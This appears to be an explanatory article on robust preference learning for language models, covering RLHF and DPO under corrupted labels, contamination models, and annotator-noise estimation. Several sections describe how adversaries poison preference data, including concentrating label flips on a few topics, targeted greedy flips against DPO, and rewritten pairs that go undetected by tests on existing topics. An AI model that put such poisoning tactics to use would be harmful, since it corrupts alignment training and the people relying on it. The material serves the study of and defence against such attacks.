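# Learning from corrupted preference data: robust methods, guarantees and their limits

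## How models learn from pairwise preferences

Preference learning is a stage of language-model training that uses comparisons between responses. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and labels one as better, and training then makes answers like it more likely. Preference data is corrupted when some of the labels are wrong, either because annotators made mistakes or because someone planted false labels. Most methods for learning from corrupted data modify one of two standard procedures. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a scoring function to the comparisons and then trains the language model to score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Both procedures usually use the same probability model of how labels arise.

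Each data point is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt s, two responses a⁰ and a¹, and a label y that equals 1 if the annotator preferred a¹ and 0 otherwise. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests a polite apology with an explanation and a new deadline. The other suggests saying that the student was busy and that professors have to deal with it. The label marks the polite response as preferred, and reversing it would train the model to prefer the rude one without changing any of the text.

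The label need not come from a person. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes training an open model with DPO on pairs of a better completion and a deliberately worse one. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) uses similar pairs, each with one reasoning trace from Qwen3-32B and one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. These labels record which model wrote each trace, so a label is wrong when the smaller model happens to reason better, even though nobody misjudged the pair.

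### From labels to a reward

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that every response has a true reward r⋆(s, a), a single number for how good it is, and that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(a¹ preferred to a⁰) = σ(r⋆(s, a¹) − r⋆(s, a⁰)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. A reward gap of 0 gives an even split, a gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the annotator perceives each response's reward plus a random disturbance and picks the response with the larger total. The logistic formula follows if the disturbances are independent and have the standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail).

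Clean data therefore includes disagreement. At a gap of 1, about 27 in 100 clean labels favour the worse response, and that share shows how large the gap is. If a method deleted every minority label as a mistake, its estimate of the gap would be infinite.

Preference labels give information only about the difference in reward between two answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization*, which introduced DPO, that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. Comparison data therefore cannot show whether both answers to a prompt were good or both were bad.

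To fit a reward model r_φ, developers choose the parameters φ that make the observed labels most probable. With a_w for the preferred response and a_l for the rejected one, this maximum-likelihood fit minimises the average over the dataset of

−log σ(r_φ(s, a_w) − r_φ(s, a_l)).

The network is often the language model itself with a linear layer on top that outputs one number.

The slope of this loss explains much of the trouble with wrong labels. Each pair pushes on the estimated reward gap with a strength equal to the probability that the current fit assigns to the opposite label. If the fit puts the gap at 3, a correct label pushes with a strength of 0.05 and a reversed label pushes back with a strength of 0.95, so one reversed label cancels about twenty correct ones. This weighting is right for clean data, where improbable labels are rare and informative, but on corrupted data it gives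 the most influence to the labels that contradict a clear preference.

### From a reward to a policy

A policy π is a language model seen as a rule that assigns a probability π(a|s) to each response a. The second half of RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

E[r_φ(s, a)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second penalizes the policy for differing from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model before preference training. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) over the policy's own responses, and it is zero only when the two policies agree. The constant β sets how strong the penalty is. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) notes that the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward response as β approaches 0 and stays at π_ref as β grows without limit.

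The penalty is there because a reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those that annotators compared. On other responses, a policy can find text that scores well but reads badly. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recent open training recipe, therefore ran its RLHF stage last, so that the policy would spend less time optimising a reward it could game. It also took its reward model from another project instead of training one. Errors in the labels used to train such a model can carry over into a policy whose developers never handled those labels.

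Maximising the objective normally requires reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) updates the policy to make higher-scoring responses more likely.

### The DPO loss in three steps

DPO reaches the same objective without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop. The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues starts from the fact that the best policy has a closed form. For a given reward r, define

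π_r(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp(r(s, a)/β) / Z(s),

where Z(s), the sum of π_ref(a|s) · exp(r(s, a)/β) over all possible responses, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Putting this definition into the penalised objective turns it, for each prompt, into

β log Z(s) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, so the optimum is π_r. This is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

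The second step turns the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = β log(π_r(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) + β log Z(s).

This expresses the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it. It is of little use on its own, because computing Z(s) requires summing over every possible response, which is impractical.

In the third step, substitution into the Bradley-Terry model removes the obstacle. The model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(s) is the same in both, so it cancels. Replacing π_r by a trainable policy π_θ and taking the negative log-likelihood of the labels gives the DPO loss for one pair:

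−log σ( β log(π_θ(a_w|s) / π_ref(a_w|s)) − β log(π_θ(a_l|s) / π_ref(a_l|s)) ).

This is the reward-model loss with β log(π_θ/π_ref) in place of the reward. DPO is therefore also sensitive to surprising labels, because its gradient gives more weight to a pair the more strongly this implicit reward favours the rejected response. Since DPO trains no separate reward model, a reversed label affects the policy directly.

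Ray Chowdhury and colleagues note that minimising this loss is not strictly maximum-likelihood estimation of the optimal policy, because the responses in the data come from the reference model instead. This caveat concerns which pairs enter the dataset, and given those pairs, minimising the loss still maximises the likelihood of their labels.

Developers also combine the two routes. The final alignment stage in *Ministral 3* (2026) is an online form of DPO, in which the model generates new responses during training and a reward model scores them. Wrong labels can then enter through both the reward model's training data and its scores.

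### Both methods as logistic regression

Proofs about neural networks of realistic size are mostly out of reach, so the theory assumes that each prompt-response pair is described by a fixed list of d numbers, the feature vector φ(s, a), and that training adjusts only a linear function of those features. One can get such features from a language model by removing its last layer. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) note in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that real reward training may also change the features, which their analysis leaves out.

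Under this assumption RLHF and DPO pose the same statistical problem, as Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, show. Let x = φ(s, a¹) − φ(s, a⁰) be the feature difference of a pair. In both cases the labels follow

P(y = 1 | x) = σ(⟨θ_true, x⟩),

where ⟨θ_true, x⟩ is the inner product, a weighted sum of the entries of x. This is ordinary logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a list of numbers.

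For RLHF, the reduction is immediate (their Proposition 4.2). If the true reward is linear, r⋆(s, a) = ⟨θ⋆, φ(s, a)⟩, then the reward gap is ⟨θ⋆, x⟩ and θ_true is θ⋆.

For DPO (their Proposition 4.6), the assumption is that the policies are log-linear, meaning that each response has probability proportional to exp(⟨θ, φ(s, a)⟩). Let θ⋆ now be the parameter of the optimal policy and θ_ref that of the reference policy. The normalising constants cancel between the two responses, as Z(s) did before, leaving logistic regression with θ_true = β(θ⋆ − θ_ref). The regression thus estimates how far, and in which direction, the policy should move from the reference. The policy parameter recovered from an estimate θ̂ is θ̂/β + θ_ref, so any error in θ̂ is multiplied by 1/β.

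The reduction matters for corrupted data because it lets a single result on logistic regression with wrong labels serve both methods. It also supplies the benchmark for clean data. Zhu and colleagues prove that with n correctly generated labels, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate is at most a constant times

(1/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n).

The error here is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward gaps over the pairs in the dataset, and it shrinks to zero as the number of labels grows. The curvature factor 1/γ = 2 + e^B + e^(−B) is the reciprocal of the slope of σ at a gap of B, where B bounds the length of the parameter vector and features are scaled to length at most 1. Where the logistic curve is nearly flat, a large change in the reward gap barely changes the share of labels favoring one response, so a small error in that share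 means a large error in the reward gap. The factor is about 5 for B = 1 and about 150 for B = 5.

### What a wrong estimate costs

An error in θ̂ matters only so far as it makes the model respond worse. The usual measure is the suboptimality gap. Write J(π) for the average true reward of the responses that policy π gives. The suboptimality gap of a learned policy π̂ against a comparison policy π† is

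J(π†) − J(π̂).

The comparison policy π† is not always the best possible policy. In the RLHF result of Zhou and colleagues, π† maximises the true reward, and the learned policy greedily picks the response with the highest estimated reward. The gap is at most twice the length of the error vector θ̂ − θ_true. This is because the estimated reward can undervalue π† by at most one such length and overvalue the learned policy by at most another, and the learned policy's estimated reward is at least as high as that of π†. For DPO, they bound the gap by the product of the regression error, B and a factor that grows when the collected data represent the possible policies poorly. In that result, π† maximises the penalised objective, so the gap can be negative, because a policy further from the reference may have a higher true reward.

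Suppose the true reward gap between two responses is 1. Of 100 honest labels, about 73 favour the better response, and the maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap is log(73/27) = 0.99. Reversing ten of those 73 labels changes the split to 63 to 37 and lowers the estimate to log(63/37) = 0.53. The table shows the policy that results from each estimate when β = 1 and the reference model gives each response half the probability. The policy from the honest labels is the basis for comparison.

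| Labels reversed | Split | Estimated reward gap | Probability of the better response | Suboptimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 to 27 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 10 of the majority | 63 to 37 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 24 of the majority | 49 to 51 | −0.04 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 10 of the minority | 83 to 17 | 1.59 | 0.83 | −0.10 |

With β = 0.1, the default in the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, the better response gets more than 99% of the probability when the preference split is 73 to 27 or 63 to 37, but only 40% when it is 49 to 51. When the penalty is this light, an error in the size of the gap barely changes the policy, but an error that reverses the order of the two responses changes it sharply.

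Reversing ten labels shifts the estimate more when the preference is clearer. At a true gap of 3, honest labels split about 95 to 5, and reversing ten majority labels lowers the estimate from 2.94 to 1.73. This shift of 1.21 is larger than the 0.46 in the first case because the logistic curve is flatter at larger gaps.

Collecting more data of the same quality reduces the error due to chance but not the error due to corruption. If the true gap is 1, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.23 with 100 uncorrupted labels and about 0.02 with 10,000. But if a tenth of the 10,000 are majority labels that have been reversed, the estimate is still 0.53 rather than 1.

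## What an adversary may change: models of contamination

The damage that 100 wrong labels do depends on how they became wrong. A contamination model defines what may happen to a clean dataset before the learner receives it. One model contains another if it allows every corruption the other allows. A guarantee under one model therefore also holds under every model it contains, and an attack that no method can withstand under one model is also possible under every model that contains it.

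### Random flips and label privacy

The mildest model reverses each label with probability η, independently of the pair and of the other labels, and assumes that the learner knows η. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues use it in *Provably Robust DPO*. If p is the chance that a clean label favours the better response, the chance after flipping is

(1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = η + (1 − 2η)p.

The right-hand side also describes a dataset in which a share 2η of the labels are coin tosses and the rest are clean. Reversing a tenth of the labels at random thus destroys as much information as replacing a fifth of them with coin tosses. With η = 0.1, a 73% preference becomes 68.4%. A learner who knows η can subtract 0.1 and divide by 0.8 to get back to 73%, but the division also multiplies the random error in the observed share by 1/(1 − 2η) = 1.25.

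Some data collectors add this noise on purpose. Randomized response, a survey technique from 1965, protects people by sometimes reporting the opposite of their answer. *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to preference labels. The mechanism reports the true label with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite label otherwise. Any reported label is at most e^ε times as likely under one true answer as under the other, so the label reveals little about what the annotator thought when the privacy parameter ε is small.

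Matching the two flip probabilities gives ε = ln((1 − η)/η). For η = 0.1, the odds of a truthful report are 9 to 1, so ε = ln 9, or about 2.2. Zhou and colleagues note that the two models are equivalent in their unified analysis of RLHF and DPO. Their bounds on chance error include the factor (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1). For ε = ln 9, this is 10/8 = 1.25 again. Chance error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so making up for the flips takes 1.25², or about 1.56, times as many labels.

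The designer of a privacy mechanism sets the flip rate, whereas nobody sets the rate at which annotators make mistakes. The model also assumes that errors don't depend on content and that there is no adversary. If there is one, it matters whether the adversary corrupts the data before or after the privacy noise is added.

### Errors that depend on the pair

Annotators may err more often on long answers or on subjects they do not know. A more general model therefore lets the flip rate η(x) vary from pair to pair, with the constant rate as a special case. The observed share, η(x) + (1 − 2η(x))p(x), then depends on two unknowns. A split of 59 to 41 could come from a true reward gap of 1 with 30% of the labels reversed, or from a gap of about 0.37 with no errors. As long as every rate stays below one half, the data still determine which response is better, but not the size of the reward gap.

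Huber label contamination drops the assumption that a bad label is a reversed clean one. As Zhou and colleagues define it in *Square χPO*, each label comes independently from the mixture

(1 − α)G_i + αB_i,

where G_i is the clean distribution for pair i and B_i is an arbitrary distribution that may differ for every pair. Reversing the clean label is one possible choice of B_i, so this model contains every pattern of random flips in which no pair's rate exceeds α. A low average rate is not enough. If annotators reverse 30% of the labels on a fifth of the pairs and 5% on the rest, only a tenth of the labels are wrong, but the safe choice for a Huber guarantee is α = 0.3.

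In Huber contamination, the pairs that get bad labels are chosen at random. The adversary can make those labels as misleading as possible, but cannot target particular pairs or see the other labels first.

### Adversaries who choose their targets

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) treats wrong labels as outliers. In this model a few pairs receive an extra term δ_i in the reward difference,

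P(y_i = 1) = σ(⟨θ_true, x_i⟩ + δ_i),

and δ_i is zero for all the others. A large negative δ_i makes the label almost certainly 0, whatever the true rewards are. The guarantee for the paper's estimator, which looks for the outliers while it learns the reward, requires the number of wrong labels to grow more slowly than the dataset. If 1,000 pairs contain 100 wrong labels, 100,000 pairs might contain 1,000, but not 10,000. This leaves out an adversary who controls a constant share of the data.

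Strong label contamination includes that adversary. In the definition Zhou and colleagues use, the adversary inspects all n samples and then assigns any label to at most αn of them. The model covers the sparse outliers if they affect at most αn pairs.

A budget of K flips allows exactly the same changes when K = αn, because a yes-or-no label can only be kept or reversed. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) ask how few flips make DPO learn a policy the attacker has chosen. They prove that the number is at least ‖g†‖/(2β), where g† is the gradient of the clean DPO loss at the target policy. Since g† is a sum over the dataset, ten times as much data of the same kind makes this bound roughly ten times as large. Some targets can't be reached with any number of flips, because the attacker can only reverse existing comparisons. A flip budget also doesn't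 cover attackers who add new pairs.

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) lets the attacker rewrite the compared responses as well as the labels, in up to a fraction α of the pairs. Such an attacker can create comparisons on matters that the honest data don't cover, whereas one who can only flip labels is limited to the feature differences already in the dataset. This model is the most general of those that count corrupted pairs, and its guarantees are correspondingly pessimistic because it treats an annotator's slips as expert sabotage.

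Papers in this literature use the names of contamination models inconsistently. Mandal and colleagues call their assumption the Huber contamination model, but their attacker inspects the data before changing it, which makes it strong contamination. Bateni and Dalalyan (2019), in *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex*, call strong contamination "adversarial contamination" and keep Huber's name for outliers drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Readers who relied on the name alone would underestimate what the theorems of Mandal and colleagues cover. It is safer to check in each paper what the attacker can see and change.

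Huber contamination does not fit exactly inside the strong model, because its number of bad samples is random. With 1,000 pairs and α = 0.1, that number averages 100 but can easily reach 110. Bateni and Dalalyan also show that a method's expected error under Huber contamination is at most its worst-case error with a fixed 2αn bad samples, plus a remainder multiplied by e^(−nα/3). In this example that factor is about 3 in 10^15, so doubling α is more than enough to cover the random variation.

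### When a few people hold many labels

A hostile annotator controls every label they supply, which a model that only counts corrupted labels does not capture. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) studies hostile voters in rankings built from pairwise votes. Honest voters follow the Bradley-Terry model. Hostile voters can collude, and they know the true scores, the algorithm and every honest vote. They cannot choose which pairs they vote on, because the algorithm assigns pairs to voters before voting starts.

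Strong label contamination includes this model if α is at least the share of labels that hostile people supply. But here the learner also knows which labels came from the same person. The algorithm of Datar and colleagues has many voters compare one object with the same set of others. It adds up each voter's answers in many combinations and removes voters whose totals lie far from the median if there are enough such voters to matter. In simulations with 200 objects, a standard ranking method without this filter produced a nearly random order once about 30% of the voters voted against the true order.

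The filter is hard to apply to language-model data. It needs the same people to answer many overlapping questions, and Datar and colleagues note that most datasets do not record who cast which vote. The theory is also loose, with thresholds so high that the filter would do nothing for fewer than about 10^21 objects, so their experiments used lower ones.

Annotators can also distort the data without meaning to sabotage training. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers annotators who misreport their preferences to pull the final policy towards their own views, and looks for a training method that removes this incentive without paying them to be honest. Models that assume an honest majority and a hostile minority don't cover this case, because every annotator may have a reason to exaggerate.

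### One dataset under every model

The example dataset has 1,000 pairs, 100 on each of ten topics. Each pair compares a careful answer with a careless one, the true reward gap is 1, and the honest labels in each topic favor the careful answer 73 to 27. All pairs within a topic have the same feature difference, and topics share no features, so the estimate for a topic depends only on its own labels. Each contamination model in the table has 100 bad labels, or an average of 100 if the number is random. A topic counts as reversed when the careless answer has the higher estimated reward.

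| Model | Where the bad labels go | Average split in the worst-hit topic | Estimated gap there | Topics reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | None | 73 to 27 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Random flips, η = 0.1 | Evenly over all topics | 68.4 to 31.6 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Pair-dependent flips | 30% of labels in two topics, 5% in the others | 59.2 to 40.8 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Huber, α = 0.1 | At random, always favouring the careless answer | 65.7 to 34.3 | 0.65 | 0 |
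| Sparse outliers | 33 large offsets in each of three topics | 48.9 to 51.1 | −0.04 | 3 |
| Strong label contamination, or K = 100 flips | 24 majority labels in each of four topics | 49 to 51 | −0.04 | 4 |
| Strong contamination of labels and responses | 100 pairs rewritten to concern an eleventh topic | 0 to 100 | As low as the fit permits | The new one |
| One hostile annotator in ten, pairs assigned at random | About ten pairs in each topic | 65.7 to 34.3 | 0.65 | 0 |
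| One hostile annotator in ten, one topic each | A whole topic | 0 to 100 | As low as the fit permits | 1 |

Suppose the policy always gives the answer with the higher estimated reward, and users ask about the ten topics equally often. Each reversed topic then lowers the reward by 1 unit on a tenth of the prompts. The 100 random flips don't lower the reward, because they weaken every preference without reversing any. The 100 chosen flips lower the average reward per prompt by 0.4 units.

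Most of this harm comes from concentrating the bad labels on a few topics. An adversary who places outliers without seeing the labels reverses three topics. One who sees the labels reverses four, because they waste no outliers on the 27 labels per topic that already favour the careless answer. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves, in a general framework, that the problems some algorithm can solve are the same whether or not the adversary sees the sample. The two kinds of adversary may still do different amounts of damage to a given method on a given dataset. Unlike random noise, even an adversary who cannot see the sample may plan the corruption.

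The attacker who can rewrite responses could also reverse four topics, but the table shows that this attacker can instead supply every label on the eleventh topic, which label flips do not allow. If the 100 rewritten pairs come from the old topics in proportion to their splits, the estimates there hardly change, and a test on those topics would not reveal the attack.

The two rows for a hostile annotator differ only in how the work was divided. When each person labels pairs from all topics, the hostile annotator only weakens the preference recorded on each topic, but when each person labels one topic, the hostile annotator's topic has no honest labels.

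### Chosen flips in a trained policy

The same contrast appears when topics share features. For logistic regression, a pair contributes (σ(⟨θ, x⟩) − y)x to the gradient of the loss, so changing y from 1 to 0 adds exactly x, whatever the value of θ. Yang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for DPO with log-linear policies, where the shift is β times the feature difference. Flipping 100 labels therefore shifts the gradient by the sum of 100 fixed vectors. Random flips add up to roughly 100 times the average vector, which mainly pulls the estimate towards zero. An attacker can instead choose flips whose vectors point in one useful direction.

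Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) measured the difference in a companion paper on defences, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, using 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit. They trained log-linear policies on fixed text features and flipped 48,000 labels, or 30%, in three ways. One attack chose pairs at random, and another chose the pairs with the largest feature differences. The third, a targeted attack, aimed to move the policy as far from the reference as clean training would, but in the opposite direction. Finding the best set of flips is computationally hard in general, so the targeted attack picked pairs greedily, one at a time. This brought the gradient within about 9% of what the target required.

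The table shows the KL divergence between each trained policy and the policy that plain DPO learned on clean labels, computed over 100 candidate responses per prompt. The second row uses Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' correction for random flips, with the flip rate set to the true 30%.

| Training method | Random flips | Longest feature differences | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
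| DPO corrected for random flips | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

With plain DPO, the targeted flips moved the policy about seven times as far as the same number of random ones. A defence that assumes the wrong contamination model can do more harm than no defence. The correction assumes random flips and worked well on them, but it made both attacks worse. It multiplies the influence of every label by 1/(1 − 2η), which is 2.5 here. This restores the preferences that random flips had weakened, but it also amplifies the effect of an attack.

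These figures measure distance from the clean policy and do not directly measure response quality. Yang and colleagues describe the 30% rate as a severe stress test, not as an estimate of how much real data attackers control.

### Why no method survives a hostile half

At η = 1/2, random flipping makes every label a coin toss, and the factor 1/(1 − 2η) becomes infinite. Datar and colleagues prove that an adversary who controls half the labels can hide which answers are better by imitating honest voters. Their proof compares two worlds. In the first, the careful answers are better, the honest half of the voters say so, and the hostile half vote as honest people would if the careless answers were better. In the second, the careless answers are better, and the two halves have swapped roles. Both worlds produce the same data with the same probabilities, so any algorithm must behave the same way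 in both and be wrong in at least one, however much data or computing power it has. If more than half of the voters are hostile, the surplus can vote honestly, and the argument still applies.

The tolerable fraction of corrupted labels is at most one half, and it is lower when honest preferences are noisy. If every pair has a gap of 1, an adversary with strong label contamination needs to reverse only 23% of all labels to make the votes even. The votes would also be even if the careless answers were better and the adversary reversed 23% of the labels in the other direction. At a gap of 3, the adversary must reverse 45% of the labels, and this figure approaches one half only as honest annotators become unanimous.

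The limit also applies within each topic. The attacker who reversed four topics controlled 10% of the dataset but 24% of the labels in each of those topics. Since the topics share no features, the other 600 pairs cannot correct the result.

Bateni and Dalalyan study how well one can estimate vote shares when some of the ballots are corrupt. They find that even under adversarial contamination, no method beats the plain average by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Each ballot can move the average only slightly, so there are no extreme values for a more sophisticated method to remove. When many people label the same comparison, counting their labels is therefore close to the best possible method.

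Larger improvements have to come from information that connects the labels, such as features that several topics share or a record of who supplied each label. When votes are anonymous and the gap is 1, hostile annotators who cannot choose their pairs can split the votes evenly by supplying about 32% of them. But if the learner knows who cast each vote and has enough overlapping votes to compare, Datar and colleagues' algorithm tolerates any hostile share below one half.

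## Telling annotator noise from adversarial corruption

A developer who knows who provided each label still has to decide which labels to distrust. A label can favour the worse response for four reasons: the annotator's judgement varied at random, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes; the annotator was careless; the annotator sincerely prefers that response; or someone falsified the label. Deleting sincere preferences biases the result, just as deleting the minority labels in clean data does.

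### Four causes of an unexpected label

Bradley-Terry randomness alone can produce many labels that favor the response with the lower reward. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) generated 300,000 comparisons without human annotators. They treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true rewards and drew each label with its Bradley-Terry probability. Although nobody had made a mistake or attacked the data, 33.6% of the labels favored the lower-reward response. The share would be the same if every pair had a reward gap of 0.68, and lower if the gaps were wider, so the figure is weak evidence about human datasets.

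Mistaking this randomness for a flip rate leads to large errors. Suppose every reward gap is 0.68, so that 66.4% of clean labels favour the better response. A developer who treats the other 33.6% as random flips will set η = 0.336 and compute a corrected preference probability of (0.664 − 0.336)/(1 − 0.672) = 1, which implies an infinite reward gap.

Careless errors are labels that do not depend on the responses. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) models an annotator who labels a share q of the pairs attentively and tosses a coin for the rest. This is equivalent to flipping labels at random at rate η = (1 − q)/2. An attentive annotator may also answer arbitrarily because they have no opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) reports that one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The paper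 calls such answers non-attitudes, a term from survey research.

Sincere disagreement is common too. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined pairs on which annotators had chosen different responses in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Response length contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and an ambiguous prompt in 20% and 22%. Faulty content, which some annotators may miss or mind less than others, contributed in only 14% and 24%. A case could have several causes. The researchers inferred these from the responses, so the figures are judgements about why people disagreed.

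Falsified labels have no typical appearance, because an adversary can imitate any of the other causes.

### The limit on a single pair

Suppose 70% of a very large number of labels favour response A over response B, under Huber contamination with α = 0.1. Let p be the share of clean labels that favour A and b the share of bad labels that do. Then

0.7 = 0.9p + 0.1b.

The adversary may choose any b from 0 to 1. If every bad label favours A, then b = 1 and p = 0.6/0.9, or 66.7%. If every bad label favours B, then b = 0 and p = 0.7/0.9, or 77.8%. Each value of p in between corresponds to some b. All these pairs of b and p give the same label probabilities, so no method can tell them apart, however many labels it has. We can therefore conclude only that the true reward gap lies between log(0.667/0.333) = 0.69 and log(0.778/0.222) = 1.25.

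Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, prove the general result. If a share Q of the labels favours A, the clean share lies between

(Q − α)/(1 − α) and Q/(1 − α),

cut off at 0 and 1, and no narrower interval is justified without further information. If the adversary can choose which labels to change, the interval widens to Q ± α. In the example the clean share could then be anywhere from 60% to 80%, and the gap anywhere from 0.41 to 1.39. They argue that analysts should report such intervals instead of a single estimate.

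The observed share Q always lies inside the interval, so labels on one pair can never prove that corruption took place. They can still show which response is better. Under Huber contamination with α = 0.1, A is certain to be the better response if more than 55% of the labels favour it. The threshold rises to 60% if the adversary chooses which labels to corrupt.

The table gives four explanations of the same 70%. The last column assumes that honest people make a fresh random judgement each time, except in the row for firm disagreement.

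| Explanation | Clean share for A | True reward gap | Chance that one person gives the same label twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry randomness only | 70% | 0.85 | 58% |
| Careless errors, η = 0.1 | 75% | 1.10 | 58% |
| 70% of people always choose A, 30% always choose B | 70% | No single gap | 100% |
| A tenth of the annotators are hostile and always choose B | 77.8% | 1.25 | 69% |

Two different people agree 58% of the time in every row, so asking more people the same question cannot distinguish between the explanations. Asking the same people again can distinguish between some of them.

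### How often annotators agree

Recent studies have measured both kinds of agreement. *TaP* (2025), which describes a system for generating preference data, compared human and language-model annotators on 300 samples. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat comparisons of chatbot answers after three days. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset of human ratings of chatbots, for repeated or nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a 2025 study of repeated labels in four language tasks.

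| Who is compared | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Different people | *TaP* | Nearly 80% agreement |
| Four people per pair, MultiPref | Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Preferences diverge on 39% of pairs |
| Three to five people per pair, HelpSteer2 | Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Preferences diverge on 24% of pairs |
| Different language models | *TaP* | Over 90% agreement |
| The same person after three days | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 68.0% agreement on 75 comparisons |
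| The same person, four language tasks | Xu and Jurgens | Inconsistent about 25% of the time |
| The same person, PRISM | Ghafouri and colleagues | Ratings at least 15 points apart in 20% of cases |

How often annotators agree depends heavily on how close the two responses are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had called one response slightly better chose it again in 17 of 29 cases, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The repeat judgment matched the first in 34 of the other 46 comparisons. People agreed with themselves less often in one study than different people agreed with each other in another, but this comparison means little because the studies used different pairs. To measure how much disagreement comes from stable differences in taste, a developer needs to know how often people agree with themselves and with each other on the same pairs.

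High agreement also doesn't guarantee accurate labels, because language models that agree on 90% of pairs may share a bias, such as one towards longer answers. Liu and colleagues cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets. If such a figure comes from disagreement, it mixes all four causes, so a developer should not use it as η.

### Asking the same person twice

Liu and colleagues propose repeated questions as a test of attention. If attentive annotators contradict themselves with probability r, and inattentive ones toss a coin, the chance that two labels match is

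1/2 + q(1 − 2r)/2.

The test compares people only with themselves, so an unusual but stable taste does not count against them. It can count against them when their labels are checked against an expert's judgement. Such checks also require many labels. For three datasets, Liu and colleagues calculate that an expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 labels per annotator to identify inattention reliably, even if the expert knew the exact share of people who prefer each response. The number is high because people are almost evenly split on most pairs in those datasets, and on such pairs an attentive annotator's labels look much like coin tosses.

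The formula gives q only if r is known. With the 68% agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, q = 0.36 and the flip rate is 32% if attentive people never contradict themselves. If they contradict themselves on 20% of the pairs, q = 0.6 and the flip rate is 20%. If they do so on 32% of the pairs, q = 1, so everyone was attentive and the flip rate is zero. Repeating only pairs with an obvious winner, where r should be small, can narrow this range, provided people are as attentive on those pairs as on the rest.

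Repeating comparisons to check an annotator's consistency does not protect against a competent adversary. Someone who always chooses the worse response is perfectly consistent, so they score better on this check than an honest annotator. A more careful adversary can contradict themselves occasionally to look like an honest annotator.

### Comparing annotators with each other

When several identified annotators label the same pairs, a developer can estimate each annotator's accuracy without knowing any correct answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the standard method, originally for medical records. The model assumes that every question has one true answer, that each annotator has a fixed chance of giving each label for each true answer, and that annotators err independently of one another. An annotator's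 table of these chances is called a confusion matrix.

In the simplest version each annotator i has a single accuracy a_i, whichever response is truly better. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Start with a guess at the probability that A is the true answer for each pair, such as the share of votes for A.
2. Estimate each annotator's accuracy as the average probability that the current guesses give to the answers this person chose.
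3. Recompute the probability for each pair, giving annotator i's vote the weight log(a_i/(1 − a_i)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose one annotator with 90% accuracy chooses A and two with 60% accuracy choose B. The weights are 2.20 for A and 0.41 + 0.41 for B, so the model gives A a probability of 80% although B has more votes. An annotator with 50% accuracy has a weight of zero. Below 50% the weight is negative, so a vote for B counts as evidence for A.

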